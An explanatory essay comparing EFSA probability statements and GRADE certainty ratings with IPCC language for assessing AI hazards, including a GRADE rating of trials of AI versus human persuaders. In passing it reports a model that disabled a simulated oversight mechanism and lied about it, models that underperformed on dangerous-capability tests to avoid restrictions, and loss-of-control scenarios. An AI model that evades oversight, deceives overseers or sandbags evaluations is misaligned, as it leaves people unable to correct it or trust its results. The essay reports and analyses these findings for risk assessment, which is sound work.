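# Grading Claims about AI Hazards: EFSA Probability Statements and GRADE Certainty Ratings as Alternatives to IPCC Language

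## The three conventions and the shortage of direct evidence about AI hazards

Governments often ask scientists questions that the science has not settled, such as whether a pesticide residue harms children, whether a drug prevents strokes, or how far the sea will rise. The scientists have to report both their answer and how sure they are of it. A phrase like "fairly sure" is too vague, because one reader may take it to mean 60% and another 95%. Several fields have therefore developed conventions that specify what the experts judge, what scale they use, and which words or numbers may appear in the final text. People who assess the hazards of artificial intelligence (AI) have the same problem but less evidence, and they often look to the convention from climate science. Food safety and medicine have their own conventions, designed for other purposes.

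The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gives its authors two scales, confidence and likelihood. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines both. Confidence has five levels, from "very low" to "very high". A team of authors picks a level by judging the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, together with the degree of agreement. More evidence or more agreement raises confidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading confidence as a probability. Likelihood terms do stand for ranges of probability, so "likely" means 66–100% and "very unlikely" means 0–10%. As a rule, authors assign a likelihood to an event only where their confidence is "high" or "very high". IPCC authors use the confidence scale heavily, and Lacombe, Wu and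 Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, worked with 8,094 sentences from the Sixth Assessment Report that carry a confidence label.

### EFSA and GRADE

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) gives the European Union scientific advice on food safety and related matters such as animal welfare and plant pests. The European Commission, the European Parliament or a member state sends it a question, and a panel of experts answers. EFSA's rules separate its assessors, who judge the evidence and describe the uncertainty, from the decision-makers, who decide how much uncertainty to accept and what to do.

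EFSA took more than a decade to arrive at a common method. According to *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018), EFSA's Scientific Committee in 2006 only "strongly encouraged" the panels to evaluate uncertainty systematically. Ten years later every panel tried out a draft on at least one real assessment. The final text, *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018), made the method unconditional. Every EFSA assessment must consider uncertainty, name the sources of uncertainty found, and state how they affect the conclusion. Routine assessments that follow an approved procedure and find nothing unusual need only a line reporting that. According to EFSA's *Uncertainty in scientific assessments*, the guidance applied to general scientific work from autumn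 2018 and was to be extended to regulated products in stages.

EFSA requires uncertainty analysis in all its scientific assessments. During the trial, some people suggested that certain kinds of assessment did not need it, but Benford and colleagues rejected every suggested exception for five reasons. Conclusions rest on evidence, and nobody can evaluate evidence without judging its weaknesses. Decision-makers need to know how far to rely on an answer. EFSA's founding regulation requires transparency. Where the law requires a yes or no answer, assessors can still give one, provided someone has settled beforehand how much certainty is enough. And a panel with only days to work can use the quicker methods. Their most convincing argument is a shorter one: whoever sent the question did so because they did not know the answer, and if uncertainty made no difference to what they were going to do,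 they could have guessed instead of asking.

EFSA wants this uncertainty expressed in numbers where possible. Benford and colleagues recommend that assessors always try to give a probability, even when the conclusion is stated in words, since any well-defined conclusion amounts to the answer to a yes-or-no question. One reason is that words are ambiguous. Another is that words such as "negligible" combine a judgement about how probable the harm is with a judgement about whether that probability is acceptable, and assessors should make only the first. Decision-makers who receive a vague word will also turn it into a rough quantity anyway, and the experts who know the evidence are better placed to do that.

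The probability is subjective. It expresses how sure these assessors are, given the evidence they have at the time, and EFSA's experts hold that there is no single "true" uncertainty to discover. *Welfare of broilers on farm*, an EFSA opinion on chickens raised for meat, describes how its experts chose their probabilities. Each expert first judged how certain they were of each summary conclusion, choosing among three ranges: above 50%, 66–100% or 90–100%. The experts then discussed their individual answers, explained their reasons and agreed on the range that fitted best. The ranges derive from EFSA's approximate probability scale, which pairs probability ranges with verbal terms and is adapted from the IPCC's likelihood scale.

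A working group of health researchers has developed GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) since 2000 to address a different problem. A committee that writes treatment guidelines usually already has an estimate, such as that a drug prevents two strokes for every hundred patients who take it. The committee needs to know how far it can trust that estimate, given the studies behind it. GRADE rates this certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Assessors choose the rating by checking the body of studies for a fixed list of weaknesses and strengths, such as bias in the studies or conflicting results. The rating then feeds into a recommendation.

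GRADE has spread well beyond drugs. By 2020, it had more than 600 active members in 40 countries, and over 110 organisations used it, in fields from clinical medicine to health policy and environmental health (Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues, *GRADE Guidelines 30*). Researchers have applied it to diagnostic tests, prognoses, animal studies and cost estimates. *GRADE Guidelines 30* extends it to the outputs of mathematical models, which health researchers use when they cannot measure an outcome directly, for instance because it lies decades ahead or because the necessary study would be unethical. People who work on AI hazards face a similar problem.

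As GRADE grew, its guidance spread across many articles on core and specialised topics, and it changed over the years. In 2025 the BMJ began a seven-part restatement of the essentials, called Core GRADE. In the opening article, *Core GRADE 1*, Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues (2025) describe its focus as the comparison of alternative care options and recommendations for the care of individual patients. GRADE therefore best fits questions of the form "what happens to these people if we do this instead of that?" Some claims about AI have this form, but others are forecasts with no alternatives to compare, and they fit less easily.

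### Probability of a claim and quality of evidence

An EFSA statement expresses how likely a conclusion is to be true, whereas a GRADE rating is a judgment of how well the evidence supports an estimate. The two are easy to confuse because both are called "certainty".

Suppose a woman wants to know whether it will rain this afternoon. At home, she checks a forecast based on satellite images and radar, which gives a 10% chance. A month later, she is on a remote island with no forecast. The owner of her guesthouse says it has rained most afternoons this week, so she puts the chance at 80%. A report in EFSA's style would give the two probabilities, 10% and 80%. A report in GRADE's style would rate the certainty of the evidence instead, and might call it something like "high" at home and "very low" on the island, though GRADE was made for effects of treatments, not for weather.

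She can use the probability to decide whether to carry an umbrella. She can use the quality of the evidence to judge how much that probability might change if she learned more, and so whether it is worth walking down to the harbour to ask a fisherman. A second opinion probably wouldn't change the 10% much, but it might change the 80%.

Benford and colleagues give reasons why the probability cannot be worked out from the quality of the evidence. Two experiments can supply the same amount and quality of evidence about the same quantity and still leave different margins of error. More evidence can also reveal a problem that nobody had considered, leaving the experts less sure than before. Most importantly, a rating of the evidence does not contain the range of possible answers or their probabilities, which a decision-maker has to weigh. They conclude that measures of evidence and agreement may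 mislead on their own, although they are useful to an assessor working towards a probability.

A probability on its own doesn't show what evidence it rests on. Someone who has tested a coin a thousand times and someone who has no idea about a question may both answer "50%". Mastrandrea and colleagues forbid IPCC authors to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. EFSA lets assessors give a range, widen it when the evidence is thin, and list beside it, in words, any known gaps that the range leaves out. This only partly solves the problem, because the quality of the evidence shows up mostly as the width of the range, and a reader has to go to the supporting text to find the reason for that width.

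GRADE's rating is also close to what a statistician would call a probability, because it is now defined as how confident one can be that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. In practice, though, GRADE's users pick one of four verbal ratings and attach no number to it.

The three conventions differ most where evidence is scarcest. When climate scientists understand a process poorly, IPCC authors use only summary terms such as "limited evidence, low agreement", without a confidence level or likelihood. GRADE users can still give a certainty rating, which will be very low. EFSA assessors can still give a probability if the question is well defined and at least some relevant evidence exists. If there is none, Benford and colleagues allow neither a probability nor a scientific conclusion. The amount and kind of evidence therefore matter a good deal when choosing among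 the three.

### Why direct evidence about AI hazards is scarce

The fullest survey of that evidence is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues find that the evidence is now robust for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, but that researchers rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory for others, especially those that depend on what future systems will be able to do.

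The most obvious reason for the shortage of direct evidence is that the worst outcomes have not happened. Bengio and colleagues devote a section to loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think such a scenario could end in human extinction, while others consider it implausible. There are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. Their absence is weak reassurance about systems capable of causing such harm, because on the evidence available up to December 2025, the systems of the day lacked the abilities that the scenarios require. The review calls loss of control a risk "with uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". This is a fair description, but a minister could not tell from it whether the writers have 0.1% in mind or 30%.

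AI systems also change faster than researchers can study them. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight) could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The length of task that agents can handle had doubled every seven months on average since 2019, a pace that more than triples it each year. A careful trial takes months to design, run and publish, so its results tend to describe a product that the developer has already replaced. Toxicologists don't have this problem with pesticides because the molecule they study stays the same from year to year.

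Most of what researchers know about dangerous behaviour comes from tests before release, and Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between results in such tests and behaviour in use. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the change, because the models scored about the same as before.

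Artificial settings can make a model seem more or less dangerous than it is in ordinary use. In one laboratory study, a model told to reach its goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done. The study shows that this behaviour is possible, but not how often ordinary customers would meet it, since few give such orders. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In some experiments, they scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that a high score would bring restrictions, so a reassuring result may understate the danger. Drug trials also have artificial settings, but a drug cannot detect that it is being tested and change its effects.

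Some evidence exists but is not public. Developers know which data they used, what went wrong during development and how a model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves, partly for legitimate commercial and security reasons. Outsiders cannot easily check by rebuilding a leading model, because that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The result is what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities advance faster than evidence about their effects accumulates, so policymakers will probably have to choose before the facts are clear. Acting early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but the harm may occur before conclusive evidence arrives. The review makes no policy recommendations, including on which risk to take.

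A convention for grading claims cannot remove the dilemma, but it can separate assessing the evidence from deciding whether to act on it. Under EFSA's rules, the assessor must state how probable the harm is, and the decision-maker settles how much certainty justifies precaution. A GRADE panel reports how weak the evidence is, then argues openly for or against acting on it. Under either convention, a government that restricts an AI system on weak evidence, or declines to, would at least know how weak that evidence was.

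## Stating a hazard claim so that it can be graded

Experts have to agree on what a claim is before they can put a probability on it or rate the evidence for it. Two people who argue over whether AI is "dangerous" may disagree about AI or only about the word, and nobody can tell which until someone defines the word. EFSA and GRADE both start by defining the claim, but they do it differently.

### Well-defined questions

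EFSA requires a well-defined question. Benford and colleagues count a question as well-defined if someone could, at least in principle, determine the answer so that the assessors would be sure to agree on it. Their practical test is to describe an experiment, study or procedure that would answer the question with certainty, even if nobody could carry it out. The mean body weight of everyone in the EU at a given moment passes the test, although no one could weigh the whole population at once.

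Some properties, such as whether a substance is "genotoxic" (damages DNA), are harder to handle because no instrument measures them directly. In such cases, Benford and colleagues accept a definition based on a procedure. Official guidance specifies which data assessors need and how to interpret them, and a substance is genotoxic if it meets those criteria. The same approach would work for calling an AI model "deceptive" once regulators had agreed on the tests.

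Assessors should check each word of a draft question. Words like "high" are ambiguous, and words like "safe" contain a decision about how much risk is acceptable, so assessors should replace both kinds, preferably with numbers. The question should also specify the time, the place or population, and the conditions, such as whether present policy continues or a government intervenes. Assessors and decision-makers must agree on the main question, but assessors can settle any sub-questions themselves. If nobody can make a question well-defined, Benford and colleagues rule out giving a probability and doubt that scientists should assess the matter at all. This is strict, but otherwise readers could not tell what the probability referred to.

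Questions about quantities also make it easy to confuse variability with uncertainty. Suppose that talking with a chatbot moves some people's views by 20 points on a 100-point scale and leaves other people's views unchanged. That spread is variability, a real difference between people that would remain even if researchers knew everything. Uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, for instance about the average shift, and more research can change it.

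Variability and uncertainty are easy to confuse because both can be expressed as percentages. "30% of users change their minds" describes variability, whereas "There is a 30% probability that the average shift exceeds 5 points" describes uncertainty. EFSA's approximate probability scale is only for statements about uncertainty. Benford and colleagues therefore suggest picking a fixed feature of the varying quantity, such as its mean or a chosen percentile, and judging the probability that this feature exceeds some value.

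AI systems vary too, and toxicologists have met the same problem with chemicals. How much more sensitive humans are than laboratory animals depends on the chemical. This variation is part of the uncertainty when assessing a single chemical, but Benford and colleagues would keep variability and uncertainty separate when assessing many chemicals together. By the same reasoning, an assessor has to know whether a claim concerns one AI model or all the models on the market.

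### PICO and the choice of threshold

GRADE users start by writing down a PICO: the population, intervention, comparison and outcome. Training slides from Cochrane, an international network that reviews health research, give the example of patients with lung cancer (population), the blood thinner heparin (intervention), no heparin (comparison), and blood clots, bleeding or death (outcomes). The slides also advise basing the question on the needs of practice rather than on the available evidence. This is good advice for AI, where the evidence is often a benchmark score and evaluators may be tempted to ask only what the benchmark can answer. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) calls the question of interest the "target PICO". Users specify it carefully and then consider how well the available studies match it, since a mismatch can lower the rating.

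A PICO does not specify what the assessors are rating their certainty in. GRADE earlier defined certainty as confidence that an estimate is correct, or adequate to support a decision. Taken literally, this means confidence in a single number, which is hardly ever exactly right. *The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence* (Hultcrantz, Rind and colleagues, 2017) replaced this with the present definition, certainty that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. Assessors therefore have to choose a threshold. The two main options in *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) are zero, for asking whether there is any effect, and the minimal important difference, which is the smallest change that patients would consider important.

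Their example of corticosteroids for pneumonia shows how much this choice can affect the rating. Pooled randomised trials found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients given the drugs. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range in which the true effect plausibly lies, ran from 52 to 6 fewer deaths. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high", and users rate it down if the interval crosses their threshold. If the trials have no other weakness, the ratings are as follows.

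| Claim about deaths per 1,000 patients | Does the interval cross the threshold? | Certainty of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Corticosteroids prevent some deaths | No | High |
| They prevent at least 5 deaths | No | High |
| They prevent at least 10 deaths | Yes, because the true figure could be as low as 6 | Moderate |

Every row uses the same data. The trials are excellent evidence that corticosteroids save lives, and slightly weaker evidence that they save at least 10 in every 1,000 patients. An AI assessor's rating of "high certainty" is therefore incomplete without the threshold it applies to.

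The threshold also depends on what people value and can afford. Hultcrantz and colleagues discuss ticagrelor, a drug for people who have had a heart attack, which may prevent one death a year for every hundred patients. A rich country might pay for a smaller benefit than that, so reviewers there could have high certainty that the benefit is large enough. In a poor country, where the money would have to come out of other care, the threshold might be ten deaths per hundred or more, and the same trials could give reviewers high certainty that the benefit is too small. GRADE users who set a threshold for an important difference are supposed to base it on the values of patients or the public, and reviewers who would rather not make that judgement can use zero. Under EFSA's rules, assessors would have to agree the figure with the decision-maker.

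GRADE users may also change the claim after they have seen the estimate. Trials of corticosteroids for sepsis found 3 more gastrointestinal bleeds per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 5 fewer to 13 more. In *Rating certainty when the target threshold is the null*, Zeng, Hultcrantz and colleagues (2025) argue that when the estimate is so close to zero, it would be misleading for reviewers to rate their certainty that the drugs cause bleeding. They recommend rating certainty in "little or no effect" instead. EFSA assessors don't need to change a yes-or-no claim in this way, because a 3% probability of "yes" is also a 97% probability of "no".

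### Whether, how much and when

A hazard claim may be that something can cause harm, that its effect is a certain size, or that an event will happen by a certain date. Each kind of claim needs different evidence. One clear case may establish that something can cause harm, and no amount of use without incident fully refutes that claim. But one case is little help in estimating how large the effect usually is or when the next case will occur.

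GRADE is mainly used for questions about the size of an effect, since its users compare one course of action with another. Researchers who study pollutants have adapted the PICO format to ask whether something can cause harm. Because pollutants aren't treatments, they replaced "intervention" with "exposure", which gives PECO. *The Navigation Guide*, a review of the industrial chemical PFOA, examines whether exposure before birth affects fetal growth, using people with lower exposure as the comparison. A study comparing heavy and light users of a chatbot would have the same form.

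GRADE is least suited to claims that an event will happen by a deadline. The nearest thing in medicine is a prognosis. *The HEART score in predicting major adverse cardiac events* describes a planned review, using GRADE, of patients who arrive at an emergency department with a suspected heart problem. A "high" rating there means that the reviewers are very confident that the true prognosis is close to the estimate. EFSA has a similar format for questions such as how common a disease is. *Guidance on protocol development for EFSA generic scientific assessments* calls it PO, because it specifies a population and an outcome but no comparison. But a prognosis or an incidence is a rate among many similar cases, and a claim about 2027 concerns only one case.

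EFSA's method was built for a wider range of questions. Benford and colleagues include whether an event will occur among their yes-or-no questions, and EFSA's panels have to judge, for example, whether a plant pest will enter the EU. *Avian influenza*, an EFSA opinion, tested the draft guidance on a question of this kind, the entry of bird flu viruses through wild birds. The method also covers the size of an effect, expressed as the probability that a quantity exceeds a stated value. It can be used to judge whether something can cause harm, provided that the question specifies the harm and the conditions.

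### Rewriting "advanced AI could be catastrophic"

Many people would agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but they would mean different things by it. "Advanced" is as vague as "high", and the systems it refers to change every few months. An assessor can replace it with the models on sale at a given date, or delete it if the claim concerns AI of any kind.

"Could" is worse, because a claim that something could happen is true whenever its probability is above zero. Someone who has 0.01% in mind and someone who has 50% in mind can both agree with it. Assessors will give the probability in their answer, so the question must leave out "could". "AI could be catastrophic" then becomes "AI will be catastrophic", which sounds like a confident prediction but is only the statement whose probability the assessors will judge.

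"Catastrophic" describes a harm as large and bad without specifying what kind of harm it is. One reader pictures machines that persuade whole electorates, another a company ruined by software that ignored its orders, and another tens of millions of deaths. Each of these needs a separate claim, because evidence about one is poor evidence about the others. For the deaths, the claim becomes "AI will kill a very large number of people". "Very large" needs a number, such as more than 1% of humanity. The claim also needs a period over which the deaths are counted, because a toll spread over a century is a different problem from the same toll in one year. Finally, it needs a deadline, because without one nobody could ever mark it false. The result is "before 2036 AI will cause the deaths of more than 1% of humanity within one year".

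The claim still doesn't state its conditions. As written, its probability allows for whatever governments might do to prevent the disaster. A minister considering new rules would also want a second version that begins "if no government adds to its present rules", because the difference between the two probabilities is part of the case for acting.

### The three example claims

The persuasion claim concerns the size of an effect.

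> Talking with a frontier AI shifts adults' policy views more than talking with a skilled human persuader.

The population is adults in the country that commissions the assessment. The intervention is one conversation with a frontier AI, meaning one of the most capable models publicly available when the assessment begins. The comparison is a conversation of similar length with someone who persuades people professionally or in competitions. The outcome is the average change in agreement with a policy, in the direction argued for, measured on a scale from 0 to 100 just before and just after the conversation. The claim is true if the average shift is larger with the AI, and false if it is equal or smaller. It can be true even if many individuals respond better to a human, because it concerns the average, not the variability between people. A stricter version would require a difference of at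 least an illustrative 5 points. Randomised trials of AI against human persuaders provide direct evidence, though only on particular models and issues.

The agent-failure claim concerns an event with a deadline.

> During 2027 an AI agent in commercial use, acting outside its instructions, causes a single loss above $100 million.

"In commercial use" means that a business has put the agent to work on real tasks, so tests don't count. "Outside its instructions" means that the agent took a step that its operator had forbidden or had not authorised. A "single loss" is the direct financial damage from one incident to everyone affected, excluding falls in share prices. The agent "causes" the loss if following its instructions would have avoided it. The claim is true if at least one such incident happens between 1 January and 31 December 2027, even if no one discovers it until later. An inquiry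 with access to every company's accounts and every agent's logs would settle the claim in principle, though such an inquiry is impossible in practice.

Most of the evidence for this claim is indirect. Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which a model disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, but researchers had told it to reach its goal "at all costs", so it is debatable whether the model departed from its instructions. No money was at stake either. An assessor could turn the claim into a PICO question by comparing losses at firms that use agents with losses at firms that use human staff. That question would suit GRADE better, but answering it wouldn't establish whether the $100 million loss will happen in 2027.

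The catastrophe claim also concerns an event with a deadline.

> Before 2036 AI causes the deaths of more than 1% of humanity within one year.

The claim is true if more than 1% of the world's population die within any twelve months ending by 31 December 2035, and if those deaths would not have happened but for something an AI system did. At the present population, 1% is a little over 80 million people. The deaths count whether the system acted on its own or people used it as a weapon. A war between states over the supply of computer chips would not count, because no AI system would have done anything to cause it.

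The number of deaths would be fairly easy to establish, but the cause might not be, since nobody can rerun the decade without AI. Defining the cause by a procedure, as with genotoxic substances, helps with this. AI counts as the cause if an independent inquiry with full access to the records finds that it was.

There is almost no direct evidence for or against this claim, so assessors have to rely on theory, models, laboratory results and forecasters' opinions. They don't need to list every route to disaster first, because Benford and colleagues hold that people can judge the probability of a well-defined answer without specifying all the alternatives. But Benford and colleagues also warn that people tend to underestimate possibilities they have grouped together. That warning applies here, because a "yes" covers an engineered pandemic, a war started by a faulty warning system and many other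 possibilities that nobody has thought of.

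## Rating a body of evidence with GRADE

Once assessors have settled the claim and its threshold, they collect the relevant studies and rate them together on a four-level scale. They rate each outcome separately, so the same trials can receive one rating for deaths and another for side effects.

| Certainty of evidence | What it means |
|---|---|
| High | Assessors are very confident that the true effect lies on the stated side of the threshold, or within the stated range |
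| Moderate | The true effect probably lies there, but there is a real chance that it doesn't |
| Low | The true effect may lie there, but confidence is limited |
| Very low | The evidence gives very little reason for confidence either way |

### Where the rating starts

GRADE starts evidence from randomised trials at high certainty and evidence from non-randomised studies at low. Trials assign treatment at random, so the groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. In a non-randomised study, patients or doctors choose the treatment, so the people who get it may differ from those who don't. Researchers can adjust for the differences they know about. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, justify the low start by the differences that remain after adjustment, which they call residual confounding. Suppose heavy users of chatbots are lonelier than light users. The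 chatbots may have made them lonely, or lonely people may turn to chatbots, and adjusting for age and income wouldn't settle which.

Studies with no comparison group also start at low certainty, and assessors almost always lower them to very low. Guyatt and colleagues make an exception for harms that only treated people can suffer. One study followed more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy and counted those admitted to hospital within 30 days. It found 1.64 cases of bleeding and 0.85 of perforation per 1,000 people. Bowels very rarely perforate by themselves in any given month, so these figures count as high certainty evidence even without a control group.

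This exception could matter for AI because a firm that uses no AI agents cannot lose money to an agent that exceeds its instructions. A complete record of such losses at many firms could therefore give high certainty about how often agents had caused them, although it would be less direct evidence about the agents of 2027.

### Reasons for rating down

Assessors consider five weaknesses, and each can lower the rating by one level or more.

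Risk of bias is the chance that flaws in how researchers ran a study pushed its result in one direction. Patients who know they are taking the real drug, for example, may report feeling better for that reason alone. Assessors class each study as low or high risk and then look at the whole body of evidence. If high-risk studies carry most of the weight (Guyatt and colleagues suggest a cut-off of 55% or 65%), assessors usually rate down the certainty of the evidence. In a review of ways to get young children to eat more vegetables, ten of the 15 trials were high risk and carried 69% of the weight, so the reviewers rated down.

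When there are plenty of studies with a low risk of bias and their results disagree with the rest, assessors use only those studies and do not lower the certainty rating. In trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, those with a high risk of bias suggested that the drugs shorten a hospital stay by 4.4 days, but those with a low risk suggested a reduction of one day, so the reviewers used the one-day estimate.

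Much of this depends on judgement. Some review teams rate a study as at high risk of bias if it has one serious flaw, while others require two or three. Guyatt and colleagues concede that nobody knows, or is likely to find out, how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias.

Inconsistency means unexplained differences between studies' results. Two trials might find that a drug more than halves deaths while two others find that it raises them by about a fifth. Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 3*, tell assessors to look at how far apart the estimates are, how much their confidence intervals overlap, and whether they fall on the same side of the threshold. Studies can differ widely without lowering the rating if most of them are on one side. The rating also need not be lowered if there is a good explanation for the differences, such as the patients' ages. But the reviewers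 should have predicted the explanation, including its direction, and should test no more than about three, because if they try enough explanations, one will fit by chance.

Imprecision comes from random error. Assessors rate down when the confidence interval crosses the threshold, as in the earlier corticosteroid example, usually by two levels if the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. They may also rate down when a very large effect comes from too few people, even if the interval doesn't cross the threshold, because small samples sometimes produce extreme results by chance.

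Indirectness is a mismatch between the population, intervention, comparator or outcome in question and those that researchers studied, as when a panel has to make recommendations for children based on trials in adults. This is often the most serious weakness in evidence about AI, and the next section covers it in detail.

Publication bias arises when researchers or their sponsors leave unwelcome results unpublished. The US Food and Drug Administration held records of 74 antidepressant trials. It judged 38 of them positive, and investigators published 37 of those. Of the other 36, they left 22 unpublished and published 11 as positive. Reviewers seldom have records like these, so they rely on warning signs, such as a set of small trials that all have industry funding. AI assessors have the same reason to suspect publication bias when the company that sells a model also tested it.

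### Rating up and the overall rating

Assessors can also raise the rating of non-randomised studies if they found no reason to lower it. The most common reason to raise it is a large effect, which few hidden differences between groups are strong enough to produce. If one group's risk is more than twice the other's, or less than half, assessors consider raising the rating one level. If it is more than five times as high, or less than a fifth, they consider two. Babies who slept on their fronts had about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death of babies who slept on their backs, which would justify one level.

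A dose-response gradient, in which a larger dose is associated with a larger effect, can also raise the rating. After prostate surgery, for example, each extra unit of radiotherapy is associated with a 2% increase in survival without relapse. But another factor can also produce a gradient. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee. Smoking turned out to be the cause, and heavier smokers also drank more coffee.

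GRADE's fuller guidance includes a third reason, opposing residual confounding, which the Core GRADE series leaves out. It applies when hidden differences between the groups would have worked against the result. If doctors gave a drug mainly to their sickest patients and those patients still did better than the rest, the drug is probably at least as effective as the results suggest.

A decision usually depends on several outcomes, and GRADE panels mark some of them as critical. The overall rating is the lowest rating among the critical outcomes. If trials give high certainty that a drug prevents strokes but low certainty about whether it causes dangerous bleeding, and both outcomes are critical, the overall certainty is low. This seems right, since a patient who chooses the drug relies on both findings.

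### Grading the persuasion claim

The best evidence for the persuasion claim, which compares frontier AI with skilled human persuaders, comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026). Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments, three of them on policy views. People in an online panel rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or an AI that discussed something non-political. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and afterwards people rated the proposal again.

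Some of the human persuaders were ordinary members of the panel, who don't count as skilled. Another 56 were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and 19 were professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most of them later tried again, after eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them.

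| Human persuaders | AI's lead in points (95% confidence interval) | Is the lead above zero? | Is it at least 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) | Yes | Unclear |
| Debaters after coaching | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) | Yes | Unclear |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) | Yes | Unclear |

The evidence starts at high because these are randomised trials.

Risk of bias gives no strong reason to rate down the evidence. The main concern is blinding. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell people whether their partner was human, but many could probably guess, because the AI replied within a second and wrote 294 words on average, whereas the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. It is unclear which way this would bias the result, and earlier research has not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. Missing data are a smaller concern.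 At most 5% of people dropped out before giving a second rating, and although dropout was slightly higher in the human groups in two of the experiments, the AI's lead held under pessimistic assumptions about those who left. People might also have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, but then the effect should have disappeared within months, and a little of it remained. The researchers also registered their plans in advance.

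Inconsistency is harder to judge, because other trials have found no difference. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference between AI and humans (standardised difference 0.02, interval −0.05 to 0.09), though results varied widely between studies. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tested whether AI and human persuaders could moderate Americans' views on immigration. Both moved people about 10 percentage points closer to the middle, as did a plain list of arguments.

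Most of these studies do not test the claim. The humans were generally not experts, and Walter's persuaders were survey participants offered a $1 bonus for success. Over half of the comparisons that Hölbling and colleagues pooled used a single written message instead of a conversation, and their search ended in May 2025, before the newer models appeared. An assessor who follows the PICO would leave such studies out.

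Older models may not fully explain the disagreement, though, since Walter used GPT-4o, which Hackenburg and colleagues also included. Another possible explanation is that the AI had different facts available in the two studies. Walter gave the AI and the humans the same list of arguments. In Hackenburg's experiments, the AI could use anything it knew, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

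Among the comparisons that fit the claim, every estimate favours the AI, and so does the result on each of the ten policy issues, so an assessor would not rate down for inconsistency. They should still notice that all of this evidence comes from one research team using one platform. Core GRADE seems too generous here, because a lone study cannot lose a level for inconsistency, and so the lack of independent replication does not lower the certainty rating.

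Imprecision is no problem for the claim as worded, since all the intervals lie well above zero. But the assessor would rate down the stricter version, which requires a lead of at least 5 points, because all three intervals include 5. The estimates also fall on both sides of 5, so the AI may beat canvassers by an important margin and debaters by a slightly smaller one.

The certainty rating drops one level for indirectness. The claim covers conversation in general, but the trials used only text, and canvassers usually work face to face. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting and prevented people from typing while they waited for a reply, which may have slowed the humans down. The claim also concerns the most capable models on sale when the assessment begins, which may be newer than the ones in the trials. If a government outside Britain commissioned the assessment, the population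 would differ too.

Someone might cite a more recent trial as evidence against the claim. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet argument shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. These shifts are equivalent to changes of 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a policy.

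The trial had no human persuaders, so it cannot show whether AI is more persuasive than people, and its result for open conversations is consistent with Hackenburg's finding that such conversations work. It is much more relevant to the claim that AI persuasion will change national opinion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla argue that survey experiments probably exaggerate this danger, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through a debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that the results of such studies have carried over into the real world. An assessor using Hackenburg's trials to predict an election would have to rate the evidence down much further for indirectness.

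There is little sign of publication bias. Hölbling and colleagues found some evidence that smaller studies gave different results from larger ones, but a second check did not suggest any missing studies. Hackenburg's experiments were large, and a government institute paid for them. AI companies may have unpublished results, but nobody has shown that these contradict the published ones. Under GRADE, this counts as "undetected" publication bias, so the rating does not go down. It does not go up either, because GRADE reserves rating up for non-randomised studies.

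The result is moderate certainty that frontier AI is more persuasive than skilled humans. A claim limited to text conversations in Britain with the models tested would keep its high rating.

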